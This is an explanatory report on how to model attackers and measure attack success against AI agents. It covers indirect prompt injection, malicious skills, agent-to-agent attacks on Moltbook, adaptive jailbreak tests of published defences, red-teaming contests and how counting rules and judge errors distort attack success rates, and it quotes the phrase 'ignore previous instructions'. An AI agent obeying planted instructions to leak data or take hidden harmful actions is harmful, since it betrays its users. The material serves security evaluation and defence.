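**A hostile author of content** is the attacker behind indirect prompt injection. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) points out that the attack is passive, since the attacker cannot control whether or when an agent reads the planted text. The attacker also has to guess which tools the agent has, and may never learn why an attempt failed. But the victim may not have to do anything, as in EchoLeak. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, gives the same warning about Google's email and document assistant.

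An attacker can steal data through an agent that reads untrusted content, has access to private information and can send information out. The software developer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, but not other harm. An agent that can delete files or make payments can do damage without private data or an outgoing channel. Long-term memory increases the danger, as it did in ChatGPT's Mac app.

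An agent's design can limit what an attacker can achieve. nccdavid describes a system for summarising product reviews in which one model takes the customer's requests and a second, with no access to tools or private data, reads the reviews. Ordinary software shows the second model's summary to the customer but not to the first model. A hostile reviewer can falsify the summary but cannot make the system issue a refund, so a tester would concentrate on misleading summaries.

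**A hostile user** is a serious threat when an agent has more authority than the person talking to it, as when a customer support agent can read every customer's records or grant refunds. The user of a personal assistant gains little by attacking it, because they can usually do directly whatever it can do. Testers can find the targets by listing what the agent may do and crossing out what the user may already do. Jailbreaks that harm outsiders, such as those that produce scam letters, belong on the list too.

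**A compromised tool or supplier.** Many agents load "skills", downloadable files that tell them how to do a task and may include scripts to run. Okta, which sells identity-management software, warns in *Agents run amok* that criminals are using malicious skills to steal cryptocurrency and search for passwords. It also describes how a researcher named O'Reilly put a harmless skill in a public registry and inflated its download count. Numerous users then downloaded it, although it contacted a server he controlled. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* lists the weaponisation of agents' configuration files among its main findings.

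An attacker who controls a skill has an advantage over one who sends an email, because the agent is supposed to follow the instructions in a skill. A filter that looks for instructions hidden in data isn't designed to flag them. The danger is greatest when the agent can run scripts on a computer that holds passwords or access keys and new versions of the skill install automatically without review.

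**Another agent** can be the attacker. It can converse with its target, so unlike someone who plants instructions in a web page, it can see a refusal and try again. The best-known setting is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* reports that agents there read and acted on untrusted posts every 30 minutes. This schedule removes much of an attacker's usual uncertainty about whether and when a post will be read. In under a week, the researchers' posts got more than 1,000 separate agent installations in over 70 countries to send a harmless signal. The same method could have delivered a harmful instruction.

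*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied nine days of posts by 27,269 Moltbook agents. Social engineering, which relies on persuasion and false pretences, made up 31.9% of the attacks identified, and prompt injection only 3.7%. A tester who tried only hidden commands would miss most of the attacks these agents encountered. The agents may not have planned the attacks themselves, since people typically configure and oversee the accounts, according to *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of 228,684 Moltbook posts. For a threat model, who planned an attack matters much less than whether the receiving agent will use its own permissions at another agent's request, and whether any person checks first.

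The email assistant faces the first of these attackers in its most serious form because it reads strangers' mail, can access private mail and can send messages. The hostile user is a minor concern until the developer gives the assistant access to a shared mailbox. If colleagues' assistants start arranging meetings with it, the fourth threat model also applies, even though the language model has not changed.

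### What is known about real attackers

Ideally, evaluators would choose threat models by how often real attacks fit them. Incident records are a poor source for this because they include failures that needed no attacker. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, contained 1,366 incidents in March 2026, including a pedestrian's death and a wrongful arrest, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 1,130 incidents from the same database and notes that they cover harms such as discrimination and misinformation as well as security.

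*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) uses 7,714 records to check an expert ranking of risks. Of the 6,639 with usable labels, 6,297 came from public databases of software vulnerabilities. These entries show that somebody found a flaw, but not that a criminal exploited it. The study's separate, hand-picked evidence included only 46 incidents involving agents, and classifying them again reproduced just 26% of the original labels, so an evaluator could not sensibly use them to estimate how often agents are attacked.

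Searches of the web provide more direct evidence of hostile authors. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for instructions aimed at AI systems. They confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The sites' own operators had placed four-fifths of these instructions. Further examples from two search services for internet-connected devices brought the total to 15,387.

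About 8,900 of the instructions in these web pages were meant to disrupt AI systems, often by telling them to output random numbers. Some 4,100 were meant to protect content or personal data, 3,100 to expose automated visitors, and 1,500 to promote a product, website or person. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or a system prompt. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, the models followed the instructions in up to 8% of cases when they received the page as plain text, and in about 1% or less when the page's structure was preserved.

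In April 2026, Google published a similar search of the same public archive and also found mostly pranks, attempts at promotion and efforts to keep AI systems away. The few attempts at theft were unsophisticated. But malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication as agents become more valuable targets and cheaper to attack.

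Both searches would miss a careful attacker. They began with well-known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", which someone trying to avoid detection would not use. They also covered only public web pages, while an attacker who wants one company's contract would send a private email. The 13 attempts at theft are evidence about careless authors of public pages, but they provide very little evidence about who is writing to email assistants.

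Decoy systems, or honeypots, record attackers' behaviour directly. A honeypot imitates a real service but has no legitimate users, so any contact with it is suspicious. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes four decoys that imitated Ollama, popular software for running language models on one's own computers. Over 84 days, from June to September 2026, they logged 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses. Most were automated attempts to find servers and list their models, but some visitors tried to run cryptocurrency miners, exhaust the server's resources or inject prompts.

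Totals like these exaggerate the number of attackers. One address sent 63,690 requests, more than a fifth of the four decoys' total, while the typical address sent two or three. *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs*, by the security company GreyNoise, reports 91,403 sessions on Ollama decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. Two addresses produced 88% of them in eleven days. They sent simple questions, such as how many states the US has, probably to identify the model without raising an alarm. GreyNoise thinks a professional group was compiling a list of targets. It attributes a second campaign to security researchers or bug-bounty hunters, so some of the "attackers" in such data may be people whose job is to find flaws.

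Some attacks are serious. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* describes attackers exploiting new vulnerabilities within a day of publication and taking over exposed models to run their own hacking agents at the owner's expense. In *InferD*, Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) captured a program, sent from three sources, that steals cloud passwords and keys. They designed their decoy for five classes of attacker, from indiscriminate scanners to people who use agents over many steps, and expected the more sophisticated classes to be rarer.

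These attackers mostly want computing power and credentials, and they look for servers left open. An evaluation of a company that runs its own model should include such attackers. The decoys would rarely attract a fraudster who writes to email assistants, because the decoys have no mailbox and no user worth deceiving.

### Choosing with thin evidence

How much a lack of sightings should reassure an owner depends on whether the attack would have been seen. Let q be the owner's initial estimate of the chance that criminals are using an attack, and d the chance that a source would reveal it if they were. If the source reveals nothing, the estimate falls to

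q(1 − d) / (1 − qd).

Suppose the owner of the email assistant initially puts the probability of the attack at 20%. Finding no sign of it in a source that had a 90% chance of revealing it would reduce this to about 2%, which might justify leaving the attack out of the first round of tests. If the source had only a 10% chance of revealing it, the estimate would fall only to 18%. Web searches and server decoys are much closer to the 10% case for private hijacking messages.

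Evidence that an attack has been used is therefore a stronger reason to add a threat model or test it earlier than a lack of evidence is to drop one. An attack that criminals already use belongs near the top of the list. An attack that nobody has seen in real use can still belong there if it needs few resources, the asset is valuable and victims would be unlikely to notice. Hijacking the email assistant meets all three conditions, and researchers have demonstrated it on similar products.

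Facts about the deployment justify dropping a threat model better than incident counts do. A bank can leave prompt injection out of its tests of a fraud detector that has no language model, however common the attack becomes elsewhere. If the bank later adds an assistant that reads customers' explanations of suspicious payments, it has to add those customers to its list of possible attackers before the assistant goes into use, because they could put malicious instructions in their explanations.

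## How strong an attacker the test must simulate

Suppose a team plays the fraudster, sends the email assistant 300 messages with hidden instructions, and never gets the contract. The assistant may be well protected, or the team may have used tricks the developer had already blocked, given up too early, tried one idea 300 times, or lacked the skill to find a better one. A bug in the team's software may also have removed the instructions before the model read them. The owner can't tell which explanation is right just from knowing that all 300 messages failed.

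### A checklist from 2019

By 2019, researchers had proposed many defences against evasion attacks on image classifiers, and others had quickly broken most of them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) turned the most common mistakes in testing such defences into a checklist. It calls robustness a negative goal, because a defence is effective only if no attack gets past it.

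The checklist emphasises adaptive attacks most. Testers should ask why a defence might stop existing attacks, then redesign the attacks to get round that defence. Researchers tuned the older attacks against older defences, so their failure against a new one is unsurprising. Carlini and colleagues consider a test that uses only non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". They also tell testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may still keep a secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out by querying the system.

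Other items help detect attacks that fail because of testers' mistakes. The same attack should succeed on a similar system without the defence. Allowing the attacker to make larger changes to an image should raise the success rate, and allowing unlimited changes should reduce the classifier to guessing. If doubling the number of attack steps produces more successes, the testers used too few. They should also choose attacks that differ from one another and from those the developers used to train the defence.

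A similar check for the email assistant would be to turn off the filters and put the forbidden instruction in the user's own request. If the assistant still doesn't send the contract, perhaps because it can't handle attachments, the 300 failures are no evidence that it resists hidden instructions.

Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could satisfy every item on their list. They wrote the list for image classifiers, and its advice on gradients doesn't help a tester who can only send messages to a closed model. Its general principles have remained more useful, partly because developers of defences for language models repeated the same mistakes.

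### Twelve defences that had looked secure

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of them, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The developers had typically tested with fixed collections of known attacks, or with general-purpose attack software on a small computing budget. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence, gave them plenty of computing power, and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. The attack success rate against one defence rose from a reported 2% to 96%, and the most resistant of the four detectors let through 71% of attacks.

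They also ran a contest with over 500 participants. On a selected subset of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. A company's own team of three testers can't expect to match the combined results of several hundred people.

The original near-zero figures may have been accurate for the attacks that produced them, but it was a mistake to treat them as evidence about attackers who see the defence before choosing their attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, a paper from June 2026, also found that every type of defence it tested did worse against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones.

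The twelve results don't show how often a real product would fail. Nasr and colleagues tested each defence separately and didn't measure how hard it was to break. They advise against comparing the defences by these numbers, because the tests differed. The detectors they defeated can still be useful against unsophisticated attackers.

### From government tests to a public contest

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, had found the same problem in January 2025. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a new Anthropic model, in the public test environment AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks specifically for this model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time.

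The team developed the new attacks on one set of user tasks and measured them on another. Otherwise, the 81% might have reflected attacks that worked only on the tasks used to develop them. The attacks also worked in three other simulated workplaces, so an attacker may not need to know much about the workplace they are targeting.

Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate across five harmful tasks, from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. The model's output varies between attempts, so the same message can fail at first and work later.

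CAISI later helped to analyse a much larger contest run by the security firm Gray Swan with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, participants tried to hijack agents built on 13 models and succeeded at least once against each. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. To count as a success, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

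A few skilled people disproportionately influenced these results. One participant submitted the most widely effective family of attacks, 63 near-identical texts that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If that person had not entered, several models would probably have looked safer. Organisers can try to attract such people with prize money. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the relaunched contest offers $300,000 in prizes, compared with $40,000 for the earlier one.

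The contest also showed that a test's result depends on which model its attacks were collected from. The organisers tried 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 on the other models, where they succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks they tried on Opus 4.5 that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, worked. A developer who tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones may therefore get a reassuring result that is very little evidence of the model's security.

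Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on this kind of vulnerability because contestants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers would usually know less, but they might be more skilled or better equipped than the average contestant, so the rates are not a true upper bound. In a separate Gray Swan test, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, very strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 on the first attempt 4.7% of the time, about nine times the rate in the contest. The two tests used different scenarios and rules, which may explain part of the difference.

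### Stronger attackers, and a defence that held

By autumn 2026, attacks from the Gray Swan contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this meant that developers had solved prompt injection. In each of 100 scenarios, 16 AI agents searched for a working attack. They shared notes, could see one another's best results, and had up to 320 attempts in total. The researchers then varied which model powered the attacking agents.

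| Model under attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, all 320 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |

*Share of scenarios in which the attackers succeeded.*

Gemini 4 Argon resisted all three of the weaker Gemini attackers in every scenario, although other results in the paper give one of those attackers a 0.9% success rate. When Argon attacked a copy of itself, it succeeded in a third of the scenarios. The same defence could therefore look perfect or seriously flawed, depending on the attacker.

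These results are for the model alone, because Google had turned off the defences outside it. The attackers only had to trigger a harmless action unrelated to the user's task. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless actions to separate a model's ability to ignore planted instructions from its ability to recognise danger. A model might be more likely to resist a riskier instruction, such as one to forward a contract.

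Defences outside the model may hold up better. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent, which checks every action an agent requests against fixed rules. Progent cut the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written with knowledge of Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. The researchers used one small model and one hand-written attack template, and they say they did not test a stronger, optimised attack. Their result justifies investigating such defences further, but it isn't comparable to surviving the attacks of Nasr and colleagues.

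### What zero successes can show

Sometimes every attack fails. If each attack independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is reasonably compatible with *n* failures, testers can set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If all 300 attacks fail, testers can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%, because a higher rate would produce 300 straight failures less than 5% of the time.

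| Attacks, all failed | Upper limit on the success rate (95% confidence) |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The limit applies only to attacks like those in the sample and can be misleading for others. In the experiment with Gemini 4 Argon, each of the weaker attackers that broke none of the 100 scenarios had made 150 attempts per scenario, or 15,000 in all. If each scenario counts as one trial, the formula puts such an attacker's success rate below 3%. That was a reasonable conclusion about that attacker, but the strongest one succeeded in 13% of the same scenarios with the same number of attempts. Another 15,000 attempts by the weaker attacker would not have shown how often the strongest one succeeds.

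The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were independent, the result would put the attack success rate in similar ones below about 2.3%. That is impressive for an agent that reads web pages, but "solved" is too strong. In a more general test by Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against the same model 2.0% of the time.

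Random sampling is also a poor way to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random inputs. A million random tests would have only a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker who understands the system might find it directly. Testers therefore need to search for failures instead of collecting more random samples.

### Thousands of attempts and a few ideas

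The formula also assumes that attacks are independent, but automated attackers often break this assumption by rewording whatever worked before. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied two attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, that use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. Against one small language model, PISmith broke 69% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model to resist each collection and tested both copies with three attacks that neither copy had seen.

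PISmith's collection was larger than RL-Hammer's but produced the weaker defence. The most successful of the three attacks hijacked the model trained on PISmith's collection in 47.5% of tasks, compared with 27.5% for the model trained on RL-Hammer's. PISmith's collection also did worse in two of the three other set-ups, which varied the model and the training method.

These results are less decisive than they sound because the test had only 40 tasks. The main comparison is 19 hijackings against 11, and the gaps in the other three set-ups were only one or two tasks. Zorz (2026) adds in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose those 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them.

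A second experiment gives more direct evidence of repetition. He and colleagues had a language model describe how each working attack misled the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They condensed these descriptions into a short list of recurring strategies and had a model grade how well the list explained attacks from another source. If the tools had kept finding new strategies, the grades should have risen as the collections grew. But the grades for RL-Hammer levelled off early, and those for PISmith stagnated or fell. A third tool, which the researchers rewarded for finding new strategies, reached about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, while RL-Hammer stayed near 0.2. The grades depend on a language model's judgement and on one outside source of attacks, so they measure variety only roughly.

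Repetition affects failed attacks in the same way. Suppose the team's 300 messages to the email assistant consist of six ideas, each reworded 50 times. If *m* is the number of messages per idea and *r* is the correlation between the outcomes of messages that share an idea, a standard approximation for the number of independent attacks is

effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1)r].

| Correlation within an idea | Effective number of attacks | Upper limit on the success rate |
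| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 51 | 5.7% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 22% |
| 1 | 6 | 39% |

If all rewordings of an idea succeed or fail together, 300 failed attempts based on six ideas provide only as much evidence as six independent failures. The assistant could then be vulnerable to more than a third of the ideas that such a team might have. The team can't use its own results to estimate how closely the outcomes of rewordings are correlated, because every attempt failed. It would need results from earlier tests in which some attacks worked.

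Reporting the number of ideas as well as the number of messages would help, but testers would first have to agree on what counts as a different idea. *AutoPI* (2026) points out that the field has no fixed, shared classification of injection techniques for this purpose. Simple measures of variety are easy to satisfy without finding anything new. For example, RL-Hammer's developers reported that their tool met its requirement for diverse attacks by changing capitalization and adding irrelevant text.

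### Worst-case and realistic attackers

Nasr and colleagues assume that the simulated attacker knows the defence and has ample computing power. They would not call a defence secure if a cluster of processors could beat it in a day. They reason that a test with a weaker attacker partly measures how little effort the testers made. Knowledge of a defence also tends to spread, and secrecy may offer little protection anyway. Against one of the twelve defences they tested, their attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the design and 95% with full knowledge.

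Critics such as Eykholt and colleagues reply that a worst-case test ignores the alarms, costs and other obstacles that real attackers face. Real attackers also often prefer simple methods. Willison highlights a finding by Microsoft's AI red team that simple prompts matter more than gradient calculations for attacking language-model products.

The two sides disagree less than the dispute suggests. Carlini and colleagues ask that any defence meant for security have a threat model that realistically describes some adversary. They expect a worst-case test of a self-driving car's vision to look very different from a test of a spam detector whose attackers can't access the model.

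Which attacker to assume depends on the decision the test will inform. Assuming a worst-case attacker suits a developer deciding whether to advertise a defence as secure, or whether the email assistant can safely rely on the model alone, without a confirmation step. It also suits products that are hard to update, and models that thousands of companies will use in ways their developer can't foresee. Assuming a realistic attacker is more useful to an owner deciding which of two weaknesses to fix first, how much to spend on monitoring, or whether to keep a product running while engineers work on a fix.

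If the bank really blocks a card after three suspicious payments, a fair test should include that limit because it is part of the system. A limit that depends on the attacker's ignorance or lack of persistence is much less reliable. For example, the fraudster can send the victim only a few messages before the victim grows suspicious, but if anyone can buy the email assistant, the fraudster can open an account, practise on their own mailbox thousands of times, and send only the message that worked. CAISI's attacks suggest that this could succeed, because they carried over to tasks and workplaces the testers had not practised on.

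The word "adaptive" can obscure this difference. He and colleagues note that machine-learning researchers use it for an attacker who knows the defence, while security specialists use it for one who keeps revising an attack based on how the target responds. The fraudster with a practice account can keep revising an attack without knowing how the filters are designed, so an evaluation report should state which kind of attacker the testers imitated.

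### Reporting success against effort

Testers don't have to choose a single level of attacker effort if they report how the success rate changes with effort. In the Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5, the success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If a system reliably blocks attackers after one failure, its owner can look mainly at the one-attempt rate. The owner of an agent that reads unlimited messages from strangers should look at the 100-attempt rate and expect a higher one with more attempts. Reports seldom include these figures. In early 2026, VentureBeat compared three AI developers and found that only one had published success rates by number of attempts.

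Effort can also become a price. *TRACE* (2026) defines the cost of a successful jailbreak as

average effort per goal / attack success rate,

and then divides the cost with a defence by the cost without it. Suppose that testers of an unprotected email assistant send an average of four messages per goal and achieve 80% of their goals. Each success costs 4 / 0.8 = 5 messages. With the defences on, they send an average of 90 messages and achieve 12%, so each success costs 90 / 0.12 = 750 messages. The defences have made an attack 150 times as expensive.

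Both sides of the dispute can use these figures, because someone interested in the worst case can see that the defences still fail, and the owner can compare the price of a successful attack with the value of the contract. Even with the ratio of 150, a success costs only $7.50 if an AI agent can write and send messages for a cent each. That figure is also an average across goals, and one valuable document might take 20 messages while another takes several thousand.

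If no attack succeeds, the formula divides by zero and gives no price. The testers can then report only how much they spent, and a fraudster with a better idea may succeed for less.

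## What an attack success rate measures

Suppose the developer of the email assistant reports an attack success rate of 12%, and a competitor reports 30% for a similar product. A buyer couldn't tell from these figures alone which assistant is safer, because the two companies may have allowed different numbers of attempts, used judges that make different mistakes, or chosen goals of different difficulty. Any of these differences could produce the gap even if a fraudster would find both products equally easy to exploit.

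### The number and the quantity behind it

Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical trial to explain the problem. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. These percentages describe the people in the trial, but a doctor wants to know about future patients. Statisticians call the observed number an estimate and the unknown quantity it estimates an estimand. Likewise, if attackers achieve 12 of 100 goals, the ASR of 12% is an estimate of α, the probability that attacks of this kind achieve a goal of this kind against this system.

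Comparing two attack success rates (ASRs) is meaningful if the comparison has conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the two estimands, the quantities the ASRs are meant to estimate, are worth comparing. For example, it would not make sense to compare two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. Measurement validity means that each ASR accurately measures its own estimand. Running more attacks reduces the error due to chance, but it doesn't fix mismatched estimands or a faulty measurement.

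To define α, Chouldechova and colleagues use a probabilistic threat model with three parts:

- a success criterion, *s*, which settles whether a response to a given request really counts as a breach
- a distribution of goals, which describes what attackers want and how often they want it
- the attack conditions, such as the attacker's knowledge, resources and constraints.

Unlike an ordinary threat model, this one must specify how often the fraudster wants each type of document, because α will differ between fraudsters who mostly want invoices and those who mostly want contracts.

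Testers can rarely apply *s* directly or sample real attackers' goals, so they use a judge and a list of goals instead, either of which can be inaccurate. For example, if *s* is "an outsider can read a confidential document", a judge that checks only one outside mailbox will miss a document leaked through a web link.

### How the counting rule changes the result

An ASR usually gives the share of goals achieved, so testers who make several attempts at each goal need a rule for combining them.

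Suppose they try five wordings, A to E, on each of four documents. Wording A obtains the contract and the salary list, B obtains only the contract, and C obtains only the customer list. D and E never work, and no wording obtains the diary.

| Counting rule | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| One try per document, using wording E | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| Every attempt counts separately | 4 of 20 (20%) |
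| Best single wording, used on every document | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| At least one wording worked on the document | 3 of 4 (75%) |

All four figures are correct. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published papers used the name "Top-1" for both of the last two rules. The 50% probably also overstates how well wording A works, since the testers picked that wording after seeing the results. They would need to try it on new documents to get a fair figure.

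A mismatch of this kind undermined a published comparison. In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested two ways of jailbreaking Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. Their own method, which left the request unchanged and varied the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words, scored 89%. The rival method, GCG, which adds a computed string of characters to the request, scored 31%. With the new method, Llama generated 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge, whereas with GCG, Llama generated only one response per request.

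If each attempt at a goal independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is

1 − (1 − p)³⁹².

If a model fulfils a request only 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 392 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The same request would almost never count as a success if only one attempt were allowed, so scores from the two rules don't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, in which GCG would use 392 of the 500 strings it computes for each request.

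They also repeated the experiment with 49 responses per request under every setting. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% except under the most random settings, while the share of requests that succeeded at least once rose with randomness. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but raised others from practically no chance to a small one. This barely changes the average for one try, but a small chance on each try adds up over 49 tries.

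An attacker who can repeat a request many times may not need a jailbreak. The researchers sent 160 unmodified requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, and for 83% of the requests the judge counted at least one response as a success. In an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, which rated this model among the safest, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% and many of the others scored less than 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the difference between 83% and 88% means little. The model is also old, and the researchers ran it at twice the highest randomness setting that Huang and colleagues had tried. Still, anyone who scores a new jailbreak by its best result in 50 attempts should show that it works better than sending the unmodified request 50 times.

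### Why an average rate is not enough

Two systems can have the same success rate per attempt but pose very different risks from a persistent attacker. Suppose every attack on the first system has a 10% chance of success, whatever the goal. On the second, attacks always succeed for one goal in ten and never for the others. With one attempt per goal, attackers achieve 10% of goals on both systems. With ten attempts per goal, they achieve 65% on the first (1 − 0.9¹⁰) but still 10% on the second.

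Real results fall between these extremes. The Decoder reported a 4.7% success rate for one attempt against Claude Opus 4.5. If every goal were equally easy, that rate would grow to 99% after 100 attempts. The measured rate was 63%, so some goals must have been much harder than others.

Differences of this kind can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model. One made simple random changes to the text of a request, and the other used a language model trained to write jailbreaks. The trained attacker had the higher success rate with one attempt, but by 15 attempts the random changes had the higher rate. To avoid making thousands of attempts per goal, Feng and colleagues estimate how the chance of success varies between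 goals and use this to predict success rates for larger numbers of attempts. From 100 attempts per goal, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The forecast holds only for the same attack, model, judge and kind of goal.

Attack success can be measured per attempt or per scenario, and the two rates can differ widely. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a document describing the model's tests, Anthropic reported the results of 200 hijacking attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Only 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. If all scenarios had been equally vulnerable, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 27.

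The two counts can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added a safeguard to another model, Claude Mythos 5, the success rate per attempt fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from 8 to 11. Both changes are small enough to be chance, but a company that chose its counting rule after seeing the results could report either that security had improved or that it had worsened.

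An attack success rate also depends on which attacks are counted in the denominator. In tests of its browser agent, Anthropic counted only attacks that the model encountered. Suppose attackers plant instructions on 1,000 web pages, and an agent reads 100 of those pages and follows the planted instructions on eight. The success rate is 8% of the attacks encountered, but 0.8% of the attacks planted. The 8% figure is better for judging the model's resistance, and the 0.8% figure is better for estimating how many planted pages lead to harm.

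### When the judge makes mistakes

A judge can miss real successes and count failures as successes. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. Let FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of real failures that it wrongly counts as successes. With one attempt per goal, real successes make up a share α of the results and real failures a share 1 − α, so

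expected ASR = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two equally vulnerable systems, both with α = 0.5. The judge correctly judges 80% of each system's responses, but its mistakes differ between the two.

| | TPR | FPR | Expected ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First system | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46% |
| Second system | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 60% |

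The second system looks considerably less safe, although attackers succeed equally often against both. Half of the gap comes from the judge recognising more of the real successes against the second system, and half from it wrongly flagging more of that system's harmless responses. A larger test would make the false difference look more certain. Equal overall accuracy on both systems doesn't rule out this error, so testers need to measure the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) separately for each system.

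Judging errors can change which of two models appears more vulnerable to an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave one jailbreak a success rate of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

If testers know a judge's error rates, they can solve the formula for α:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

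*ATTCK-R* (2026), a paper on jailbreaks that unfold over long conversations, gives the numbers needed. Its judge disagreed with people on 33 of 279 responses. It wrongly flagged 15 of the 157 harmless ones, an FPR of 9.6%, and missed 18 of the 122 violations, which makes the TPR 85.2%. If a judge this accurate produced the email assistant's 12%, the true rate would be about

(0.12 − 0.096) / (0.852 − 0.096) ≈ 3%.

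Most of the reported successes would be the judge's mistakes. Even that estimate is uncertain, because 157 harmless examples are too few to measure the false positive rate precisely. It could plausibly be anywhere between 6% and 15%, which would put the true attack success rate between zero and about 8%. At high rates the same judge undercounts successes, so a reported 80% would mean a true rate of about 93%. False positives therefore most distort the low rates that developers of well-defended systems like to publish.

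Repeated attempts increase the risk that a judge's errors will inflate the attack success rate, since each attempt gives the judge another chance to mistake a harmless response for a successful attack. If its errors were independent, a judge with a false positive rate of 9.6% would flag at least one of 50 harmless responses 99% of the time. Errors on similar responses tend to be correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) still found a serious effect when it compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels. In one comparison, the attack that relied most on repetition had the highest reported success rate and the lowest after correction for false positives.

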